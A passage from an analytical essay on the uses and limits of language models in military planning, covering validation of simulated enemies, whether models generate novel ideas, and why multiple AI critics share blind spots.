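Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have been more cautious. *Understanding the limits of artificial intelligence for warfighters* (Geist, Frank and Menthe, 2024) examined where AI could and could not help wargames, after its success at other games had raised advocates' hopes. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), their colleagues Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney suggest as a rule of thumb that AI is fairly safe for well-studied topics, where people can check the results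 by other means, and riskier for poorly understood ones. They warn most strongly against having it impersonate an enemy leader. Even an expert who plays a foreign leader relies on a mental picture of that leader, and using a machine adds a further gap between the portrayal and the real person. People are also worse at interpreting machines than at interpreting each other.

The best reply is that Worman and Rooney mainly worry about learning why people make their choices. A staff checking the port plan can start with the simpler question of whether the plan would survive a mined channel. The answer is the same whether a Russian admiral, an American officer or a language model thought of the mines. This reply fails once the staff asks how likely the mines are.

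### What validation would require

Wolfe relied on experts to judge how plausible the simulated Russia was, and concedes that validating its accuracy is inherently difficult. A blind test would be a modest improvement. Specialists on Russia would play some of the turns and a model the others, and a second group of specialists would try to tell them apart. If they couldn't, the model would be about as convincing as the specialists who played, but both could still be wrong about how Russia would react.

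There are few historical cases to compare simulations with. Panda and Reddie note that there has never been a nuclear war between states. Conventional wars between major powers are rare, and the famous ones are covered in models' training data. A model asked how Japan responded to the American oil embargo of 1941 can answer from memory that it attacked Pearl Harbor, without predicting anything. Removing the names and dates, as Doumanas and colleagues did with their battles, helps only if the model can't recognise the events from the remaining details.

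The fairest test would use events that happen after a model's training data ends, with the forecasts recorded in advance. Wars are too rare for this, but governments often react to patrols, exercises, sanctions and arms deliveries. Ten such incidents would be too few. If a model gave a particular reaction a 70 per cent chance in each, and the reaction followed in seven, the forecasts would match the results exactly, but a coin would also come up heads at least seven times in ten about 17 per cent of the time. Seventy out of a hundred would be convincing. If intelligence analysts forecast the same incidents, the staff could also check whether the model did better than the analysts.

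A good peacetime record could still mislead in a war. GPT-5.2's opponents had seen it hold back for many turns, but it stopped holding back when the deadline arrived. A bad record would be more informative, because it would be a good reason to ignore the model's probabilities.

Running a simulation many times is no substitute for such a test. If a model plays the enemy in the port plan 100 times and mines the channel in 60, the 60 per cent measures how often that model mines the channel when given that prompt, not how likely the real enemy is to do so. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues gives some idea of how much such a figure can vary with the model and the prompt. On the same crisis scenarios, one Chinese model, ERNIE, chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8 per cent of the time, and another, GLM, 23 per cent. Adding a few sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the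 option of a nuclear strike raised a third model's rate by eight percentage points.

The choice of country made a larger difference. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 10 per cent when the United States was deciding and 31 per cent when North Korea was. The gap may reflect a real difference in doctrine or a stereotype from the models' training text. The benchmark has no correct answers, so the results can't show which.

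### Planning without the odds

A staff can still use a simulated enemy to get a range of possible responses. It should prompt several models with different descriptions of the enemy's aims and leaders, and keep every response that the enemy has the means to carry out. Officers also need to add the kinds of response that models tend to omit. Payne's models never made a concession, so a staff using them would have had no warning of a sudden ceasefire offer. In the Arctic game, Russia never overreacted in anger, and its orders never got lost.

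The staff can then compare the drawbacks of each precaution with the loss it would prevent. In the port plan, the force loses 1,000 tonnes of supplies if mines close the channel for two days. Suppose minesweepers would prevent this, but would occupy a berth for a few hours and reduce unloading by 50 tonnes. Sending them saves supplies on average if the chance of mining is above 5 per cent (50 divided by 1,000). An intelligence officer can therefore recommend the minesweepers without knowing whether the chance is 20 per cent or 60.

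If the precaution means giving up 500 tonnes instead, the break-even chance is 50 per cent, so the precaution is worth taking at an estimate of 60 per cent but not at 20. To choose, the staff would need intelligence on how many mines the enemy has, where its minelayers are and what orders its commanders have. Another hundred runs of the model would not help.

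## Whether a language model can give planners new ideas

The fishing harbour saved the invented port plan, but the idea was hardly original, since any engineer who knew that coast could have suggested it. It was valuable because nobody on the staff had thought of it. People who doubt that a language model can produce new ideas often apply a much higher standard of originality.

### New to whom?

An idea can be new to the staff that receives it, to the military profession, or to everyone. The fishing harbour was new to the staff. A ship-scheduling method that container lines have used for years, but no armed force has tried, would be new to the profession. A method of unloading cargo that nobody has thought of before would be new to everyone.

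An idea usually only needs to be new to the staff to be useful to a planner. If a model suggests a harbour that can land an extra 100 tonnes of supplies a day, the force benefits even if an old port guide already describes it. Plans that rely on surprise are a partial exception, because the enemy may have the same guide. Even so, a well-known trick can work if the enemy doesn't expect it at that place and time.

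Ideas that are new to the staff are also the easiest new ideas for a model to supply, because its training text covers far more law, engineering, medicine and history than a dozen officers have read between them. The staff can confirm that an idea is new to them by asking each other. Somebody would have to search doctrine and past plans, many of them classified, to confirm that it is new to the profession, and no search could prove that nobody has had the idea before.

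In the Marine Corps classroom trials that Chapa and Cantu describe, the model's output often seemed redundant to students during the last and largest exercise of the year, when many of them could work in their own speciality. How much of a model's output is new therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows.

The students' heavy use of the model during mission analysis is weaker evidence that it gave them new ideas. Chapa and Cantu connect this use with divergent thinking, in which a team widens its range of ideas before narrowing it down. But mission analysis also involves a lot of reading, which could alone explain why the students turned to the model.

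Many students became frustrated when they couldn't get useful output, and many asked a teammate instead. Those who used the tool in later steps reported better answers, but perhaps only the satisfied ones kept using it. Chapa and Cantu don't report how many of the model's ideas the teams would have missed without it.

An earlier pilot had similar limits. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes Hermes, an experimental model that a Scale AI team supplied with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. Students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting asked it about regional economies, election timetables and how a particular country uses its submarines, and used the answers to form hypotheses about where they might gain an advantage. Jensen and Tadross also propose adding historical cases, so that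 a planner facing a blockade could ask how others had defeated earlier ones. All of this is existing knowledge, though it might be new to a particular staff. Tadross worked for Scale AI, and the article doesn't compare the students with a group that planned without Hermes.

### The argument from abductive reasoning

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that a model can't supply the kind of insight that commanders most need. They reason that command decisions depend on context and often have no precedent. In support, they cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from the Korean War to Ukraine and, as they read him, found no meaningful pattern.

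Their second premise is that such decisions require abductive reasoning, which they define as deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable. They contrast it with inductive reasoning, which means deciding from predictions based on earlier observations. Their third premise is that generative AI can only reason inductively, because it depends on its training text and its design inhibits new recommendations in unforeseen circumstances. They conclude that a model can't provide unforeseen insights, however the user words the request. They reject the objection that machines can also learn by running many simulations, arguing that the simulations depend on the available data too.

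The first premise is true of some decisions but can't be true of all. If war had no patterns, staff colleges would be useless to people too. Most of the port plan concerns cranes, berths and tonnages, which have plenty of precedent.

The second premise relies on an unusual definition of "abduction". Philosophers generally use the word for inferring the explanation that would best account for the evidence. For example, if every fishing boat near the port stays at its moorings one fine morning, an intelligence officer may infer that somebody has warned the crews about mines. A current model could probably make the same inference, so Wilcox and Metcalf must be using the word only for cases without any precedent.

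The argument depends on its third premise, which infers what a model can produce from how it learns. Officers also learn from past cases, and nobody concludes from this that they can never have a new idea. Wilcox and Metcalf write that AI synthesises existing concepts "into new patterns". They don't count this as producing knowledge, but a new arrangement of familiar concepts may be what a staff needs. We need evidence to settle whether models can go beyond what people already know.

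### The exercise that left out Taiwan

Wilcox and Metcalf draw their evidence from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists on their basic course had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The students used Donovan, the Scale AI system described earlier, and ended up with a proposal far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Afterwards the lead facilitator remarked that students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals ever since it dropped out of the news. Taiwan had not appeared in the scenario, the students' papers or the model's output. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a failure of abductive reasoning.

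But Taiwan is one of the most familiar subjects in US-China relations. Analysts have written about it for decades, so a system that could only extend past patterns should have raised it readily. The failure looks more like the omissions in MA-Bench, where models often did not connect a crisis with something the documents left unstated. It is still a weakness. Mentioning Taiwan would have met the lowest standard of novelty, that of being new to these students, but the model did not mention it.

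The students also missed Taiwan, although they could presumably reason abductively. The facilitator noticed the omission after watching other students make it, which is closer to induction than to abduction.

Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. They don't report trying other prompts, so their claim that no amount of prompting would help is untested. A student could, for example, have asked which regional disputes might lie behind the attack. Donovan used GPT-4o later that month in the exercise they use to illustrate anchoring, and probably used it here too. That model is now several generations old. Anyone with the scenario could give it to half a dozen current models, word the request ten different ways and count how often the models mention Taiwan.

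### Open problems in mathematics

Better evidence against the third premise comes from mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI then gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups.

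One of these three dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection adds up to a different total. If you keep doubling until you have n numbers, the largest is half of 2 to the power n. Some other sets with this property have a slightly smaller largest number, but Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2 to the power n. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

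None of the 68 problems had a known solution when Bloom chose them, so the model can't have copied these results from its training text. Adamczewski and Bloom warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solving an open problem doesn't guarantee significant new ideas, because solutions often combine known techniques, and experts need time to tell a new idea from repackaged work. This caution gives little support to Wilcox and Metcalf's argument, because a combination that mathematicians had missed since 1931 is surely an unforeseen insight, even if every part of it was familiar.

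In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points on a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems.

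Claims of novelty can still be wrong in mathematics. On Christmas Day 2025, a student, Kevin Barreto, announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, someone else pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. Military plans are much harder to search than mathematics papers, so a staff should be slow to believe that an idea is new to the whole profession.

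Progress has been quick since Epoch AI's first run. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The first run is better evidence of how often a model succeeds, because Epoch AI fixed the problems and the budget in advance and reported the failures.

### Why a plan is harder to check than a proof

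The mathematical results show that a model trained on existing text can produce new results, but not that it can produce new ideas for a military plan. Epoch AI required each proof to be written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. People therefore don't have to trust the model's reasoning, though, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

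Apart from its five successes, Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 other problems without solving any of them. These attempts used computing time, but no mathematician had to read them to find out that they had failed. If a model gave a military staff 172 bad ideas and an officer needed ten minutes to reject each one, rejecting them all would take almost 29 hours.

A checker can verify only part of a military plan. It can calculate how many tonnes would arrive across an open beach, but it can't certify that the enemy will leave the beach alone. A model working in Lean can also revise a failed proof repeatedly before submitting it, whereas a force can carry out its plan only once.

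Another difference is that Bloom gave the models their problems, while a critic of a plan mostly has to find the question. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research. In the exercise of 1 July 2025, the planners needed someone to ask about Taiwan.

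### How ideas fare when people try them

Studies of research proposals are more relevant to planning, because a proof checker can't verify a proposal or a plan. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each proposed a project on one of seven topics in language technology, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The study used software to give all the proposals the same style. In a small test afterwards, experts did no better than chance at identifying the human proposals. Then 79 researchers rated the proposals blind. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

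The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 participants, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, which is close to their median. Reviewers agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The system had written 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

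The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
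|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas above the human ideas on every measure at the proposal stage, but below them once the projects were finished. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell by more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did, and they also noticed high costs and missing comparisons with other methods.

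In six projects, the researchers replaced the expensive human evaluations that the AI had proposed with automatic scoring. Leaving these projects out did not change the conclusion. The system dates from 2024, so current models might do better, and all the ideas were about prompting language models, so the results might differ for planning. Still, an officer who reads a well-written suggestion for a plan is in the same position as the reviewers who saw only proposals. Even the novelty scores of the AI ideas fell by a full point after the projects were carried out, so first impressions of originality may be unreliable too.

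Newer models still produce a narrower range of ideas than people. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave summaries of those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by type. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the human ones. People more often replaced one component of an existing method or separated two things that others had treated as one.

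Turning on extended reasoning narrowed the range of ideas in both models Chen and colleagues tested this way. In one of them, the share of connecting ideas rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The study covers mostly science and engineering, and each model had one try at each task. The comparison with human ideas is also a little unfair, because those ideas had all survived peer review and their inventors could draw on years of experience as well as the summaries.

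If the same habit carries over to planning, a model will tend to suggest coordinating the port, the airlift and the fishing harbour more closely, and will rarely suggest abandoning the port. Connecting things can be useful. The OpenAI model disproved the conjecture about distances by connecting two branches of mathematics, but in that case mathematicians could check that the connection held. A staff that wants ideas that don't rely on connecting things will probably have to ask for them explicitly.

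### A blind test for planning

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on military plans. Such an experiment could start with 20 plans and their supporting documents, all newly invented so that no model could have seen them in training. Before anyone else reads a plan, the staff that wrote it would list every weakness and alternative it had considered and seal the list. Experienced planners from outside the staff would then submit ten ideas per plan, and so would a model working from the same documents.

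Si and colleagues offer a good template for the next stage. The model and the human planners would cover the same subjects, such as supply or enemy reactions, because otherwise the test might only measure which subjects each tends to cover. An editor would rewrite all the ideas in the same style and to the same length, and an officer would check that the editing had not changed their content.

One panel would rate novelty. It could compare each idea with the sealed list to see whether it was new to the staff, and search doctrine and exercise reports to judge whether it was new to the profession. A second panel would judge soundness, with access to mapping and supply software and enough time to check the facts. Neither panel would know who had proposed each idea. Each idea would need several raters, because the planners who checked MA-Bench's judge often disagreed with each other.

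The main result should be the share of ideas that are both new and sound, which separate averages for novelty and soundness could hide. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 ideas are new and 50 are sound. Anywhere from 10 to 50 could be both, a fivefold difference in value to the staff.

If 10 per cent of the planners' ideas and 20 per cent of the model's were both new and sound, the experiment would need about 200 ideas from each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Twenty plans with ten ideas from each side would provide that many, but ideas about the same plan are not fully independent, so a few more plans would be safer. The organisers should repeat the test with several models and prompts, since a failure with one prompt would neither strengthen nor weaken Wilcox and Metcalf's claim.

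The follow-up study by Si and colleagues suggests that ratings alone are not a sufficient test. The organisers could also pick some of the human and AI ideas at random, build them into the plans, and have officers play each plan in a wargame with and without the change. Umpires would not know which ideas came from the model. A wargame is a much weaker test than a war, but it would expose some of the ideas that read well but do not improve the plan.

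## Why language models repeat accepted views, and when that misleads

When an officer asks a language model to criticise a plan, it tends to raise the objections that most published writers would raise. These objections are conventional wisdom, the view most common in doctrine and commentary, and may be right or wrong. Some causes of this tendency are unrelated to war.

### How training favours familiar answers

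A model that learns to predict existing text also learns how common each view is. If nine books in ten recommend protecting a port with minesweepers and the tenth recommends decoy ships, the model learns to recommend minesweepers roughly nine times in ten and decoy ships the rest of the time.

Tuning on people's ratings then shifts these proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They tested this on pairs of answers to the same request, using 6,874 pairs in which raters had scored both answers as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if an untuned model gave it a higher probability.

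Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the untuned model, where α measures the bias. Tuning maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the untuned model. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e to the power of the reward divided by β. Among equally good answers, the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at about 0.6. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, so tuning shifts probability from rarer answers to more common ones of equal quality.

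Suppose there are three equally good criticisms of the invented port plan:

| Criticism | Before tuning | After tuning, γ = 2 | After tuning, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cranes may break down. | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| The enemy may mine the channel. | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| The owner of the fishing harbour may refuse consent. | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |

Before tuning, an officer who repeatedly asked for a single criticism would see the warning about the owner once in ten attempts on average. With γ at 2, the officer would see it about once in 46 attempts, even though it is as good as the other criticisms.

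Preference tuning is probably not the only reason models lose variety. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of answers from Tulu, a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. On a scale where 100 per cent is maximum variety, the untuned model scored 45 per cent when continuing poems. The score fell to 21 per cent after training on example answers and to 11 per cent after preference tuning, so more than two-thirds of the loss came before preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can leave a model either too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

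### Gaps in the public record

The training text also covers war unevenly. English-language writers have published far more about the Normandy landings than about most other operations that depended on ports, so a model has many more descriptions of Normandy to draw on. Current war plans and most intelligence are secret, and the model contains nothing about events after its training data ends. Retrieval can supply some of the missing facts, but only if somebody has put them where the software can search.

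If a model lacks a recent fact, it may confidently give the old one. In the Army War College examination mentioned earlier, ChatGPT described the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System as the Pentagon's current process for deciding what equipment to buy, although the Pentagon had already abandoned it. There may be only a few articles about a new process, compared with years of articles about the one it replaced.

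All four models in the examination chose Indo-Pacific Command when they could discuss any regional command. Boyce and colleagues attribute this to the volume of public writing about that region. They may be right, but American strategy had treated China as the main military rival for years, and many colonels might have made the same choice. The article doesn't report what the human students picked.

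### An examination in accepted theory

The War College examines its students orally after their core courses. Three faculty members normally pick three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen in advance, then ask any follow-up questions they like. Students must combine ideas from at least two courses and support their arguments with examples. In a pilot called MilBench, three panels examined ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 by voice in February and March 2026. They asked each model two or three questions from the official list, without giving it any course materials.

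Claude averaged 3.98 out of 4.33, roughly an A. The other three models averaged between 3.28 and 3.38, a B-plus. One examiner ranked one performance among the best in five years, and six of the eight examiners rated the models as average or better compared with graduating students. The models passed on their combined grades, but students need at least a B in each of three categories (integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication), and ChatGPT received at least one B-minus.

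The complaints were about depth. An examiner called ChatGPT's answers "buzzwordy", meaning correct but with little substance. ChatGPT kept returning to deterrence theory and Gemini to defence management. When two panels asked Claude the same question about regional commands, it opened with nearly the same answer both times.

Such an examination can show that a candidate knows the accepted theories and can apply them to a new question, and a model that failed it would be a poor adviser. But an answer that fluently repeats accepted theory will do well on two of the three categories, so a good grade is weak evidence that the model would notice when the theory doesn't fit. To test that, an examiner could instead write a case in which the textbook answer fails because of a detail in the documents, such as a treaty that closes a strait to warships, and count how often each model finds the detail.

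The grades are also less precise than they look. All eight examiners were volunteers who knew they were grading AI. One gave grades in the A range, then rated the models as below average or failing in the survey afterwards. The article reports that Claude's lead is statistically significant, based on 57 category grades, but these aren't independent measurements, because several came from the same examiner listening to the same answers. Claude came top with every panel, which is better evidence for its lead than the significance test.

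### Different models, similar answers

A headquarters may not escape one model's habits by using several. The best-known evidence is in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers with software that turns text into numbers and compares them. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79 per cent of requests. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

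Jiang and colleagues compared these figures only with scores for unrelated answers to different requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared them with scores for answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Those were also about 0.7, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style. Some of the effect remained, though, as pairs of answers from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

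The reply also does not refute one striking result from Schaeffer and colleagues. When asked for a metaphor about time, the newer models they tested compared it to a river in 80 per cent of their answers. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether a group of people would make it less often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out, but they suspected that most of their paid participants had used a language model to answer.

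*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* includes human reviewers for comparison, and its task is much closer to criticising a plan. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 3 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, came from three different companies. They all ran in the same software with a limit of five criticisms per paper, which may have pushed them towards the same obvious points, but this set-up alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

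### Three critics with a shared blind spot

When several AI critics review a plan, missing the same flaws matters more than making the same criticisms. Suppose each of three critics misses any given flaw 40 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a flaw is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. In a plan with 100 flaws, all three would miss about six.

Now suppose all three critics run on the same model, which always misses the same 30 per cent of flaws. Each critic still misses 40 per cent overall, so its miss rate q on the other 70 per cent must satisfy 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.4, which gives q = 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If the critics' misses on those other flaws are independent, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³, or about 30.2 per cent.

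| Critics | All miss a flaw, independent misses | All miss a flaw, 30% shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 30.0% |

The second and third critics remove about 34 flaws in the first case and about 10 in the second case. Further critics add almost nothing. An officer can't tell from the critiques which case applies, because each critic alone performs equally well in both.

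Engineers use the same calculation for backup equipment that can fail from a common cause, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies it to AI systems that audit each other. It also warns that the rate at which two critics miss the same flaw doesn't show how many flaws are true blind spots. Suppose instead that 51 per cent of flaws are merely difficult, with each critic missing them 79 per cent of the time, and that no critic ever misses the rest. One critic would again miss 40 per cent and two would miss 31 per cent. But ten critics would miss under 5 per cent, so running more of them would be worth the computing time. A staff could tell the two situations apart by planting errors in an old plan and running the critic ten times.

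The 30 per cent is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured shared blind spots in military plans. Shared errors are common elsewhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies, so the two best models on the market may not be very independent of each other.

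People have this problem too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Officers who attended the same staff college probably share some blind spots. A later replication of Knight and Leveson's experiment, using 48 programs written by AI, found substantial shared failure across 23 models.

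Giving each agent a different role, as Thunderforge does, probably helps somewhat, because a supply agent will look at pages that another agent skims. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software testing, treats as an open question whether giving agents separate information is enough or whether they also need different underlying models.

### How a summary of opinion misleads

A model's most probable answer can hide a dispute among experts. If 60 per cent of specialists think the enemy would mine the channel and 40 per cent think it would attack the cranes, a staff needs to know both views, but a model that nearly always gives the majority view makes the question look settled. For example, a model that repeated the popular story of the wargame before Midway could easily leave out the doubts about the story's only witness.

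A model's agreement with the staff can also sound like independent confirmation. Planners who learned from doctrine that an enemy usually attacks at dawn may ask a model when the attack will come. If the model answers "at dawn" because it learned from the same doctrine, the staff still has only one source. Adding more models helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A panel of k judges has roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

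When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An officer who sees nine matching verdicts might think the chance of error is negligible, when it is about one in eleven. The experiment counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. Planning questions are at least as open to interpretation as those sentences.

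The third danger comes from an enemy with similar software. Suppose two beaches are equally good for a landing, and a model recommends the northern one 80 per cent of the time. If the staff follows the model, an enemy with the same model can defend the northern beach and be right 80 per cent of the time, rather than 50. The enemy could also test a deception on its own copy to see whether the model detects it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) makes the related argument that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise.

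How serious this is depends on how much the enemy knows. It can read published doctrine and buy many of the same models, but it normally won't have the order, the supply figures or the commander's guidance. Without those inputs, the same model can give a different recommendation. Armies also planned predictably long before they had language models. No public experiment seems to have tested how well one side can predict a plan that the other side made with AI. A commander who considers the two beaches equally good can toss a coin, which makes the choice unpredictable without making the plan worse.

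### When the accepted view helps

Most accepted views in military planning are accepted for good reasons. Staffs keep a reserve because plans go wrong, and they protect supply routes because forces without fuel stop moving. A critic that always raised unusual points would review most plans badly. AI reviewers of scientific papers can make similar criticisms that are still good. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

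Inexperienced staffs have the most to gain. A junior officer planning a port operation for the first time doesn't yet know what other planners know, and MilBench suggests that a good model can supply much of that knowledge without any course materials.

A conventional answer is also a useful standard for comparison. The staff can ask a model how to approach the mission according to doctrine and mark every place where the staff's plan differs. If the plan has no reserve, somebody should be able to explain why, since the omission may be a clever choice or an oversight. The model should work from current publications because the doctrine it learned in training may be out of date, as ChatGPT's answer about buying equipment was.

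The same answer can help officers surprise an enemy. A plan that a model produces from public information is a reasonable guess at what the enemy's staff expects. Officers who want to deceive the enemy could start with that plan and look for ways to reinforce that expectation.

### Remedies and their evidence

Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers with a probability for each, which they call verbalized sampling. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary requests did. People who rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) gave an average of 1.8 for ordinary requests and 3.0 for verbalized sampling. But asking for a list of jokes scored 2.9, so most of the gain came from asking for more than one. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the method did about as well as asking a model for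 all the answers it could give, or slightly worse. An officer should ask for several criticisms, but asking for probabilities as well may add little variety.

The probabilities a language model attaches to its answers could also mislead a planner. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states with probabilities, the numbers closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Similarly, a probability of 20 per cent beside "the enemy mines the channel" may reflect how often people write about mining, so a staff shouldn't use it as a forecast. The staff could still use the numbers to find less common ideas, for instance by asking only for criticisms with a probability below 10 per cent.

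Using different models helps if the staff pools their objections, but hardly at all if the models vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right 84 per cent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. In Kohli's test, giving more weight to the better judges recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The staff should therefore put every model's objections to a plan into one list. An objection that only one model raises is worth checking, particularly if an officer can settle it in a minute with a calculator.

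Pooling lengthens the list, so the staff still has to spend time on it. A person from outside may be a better second critic than another model. In the study of scientific reviews, human reviewers rarely duplicated each other, and 26 per cent of the issues that the AI reviewers raised were not raised by any human reviewer. For the port plan, that suggests using one good model and one harbour engineer rather than five models.

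Language models also give similar answers because they draw on the same public text, and private data can help with this. A model with access to the engineering survey and last week's intelligence can raise points that no public text contains, and an enemy without those documents will find its answers harder to predict. The evidence for this is still mostly indirect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on varied examples can make a model's answers more varied, but a headquarters' files largely record its own past thinking. If every old plan in those files relied on a single port, a model that learned from them would be less likely to object to the next plan that did. The files given to the model should therefore include reports of failures and dissenting assessments, which someone will have to seek out.

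Officers can also ask directly for a minority view. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and do something else. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea from 48 per cent of the answers that had a clear main idea to about 35 per cent. However, the number of different ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the share of answers with no clear main idea roughly doubled. A request to be unconventional may therefore produce stranger or vaguer wording without a new objection.

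*Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* argues that models contain a great deal of contrarian knowledge but that the usual way of picking each next word hides it, and proposes a different way. If that is right, a more specific request might also reach some of this knowledge. An officer could ask which specialists reject the accepted view of port security, what they have published and what evidence they rely on, instead of asking for an unusual opinion about the port. The officer could then look up the names and publications to check whether the model invented them, which is the advantage of this approach. Nobody seems to have tested it on military plans.

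## How planners and models come to defer to each other

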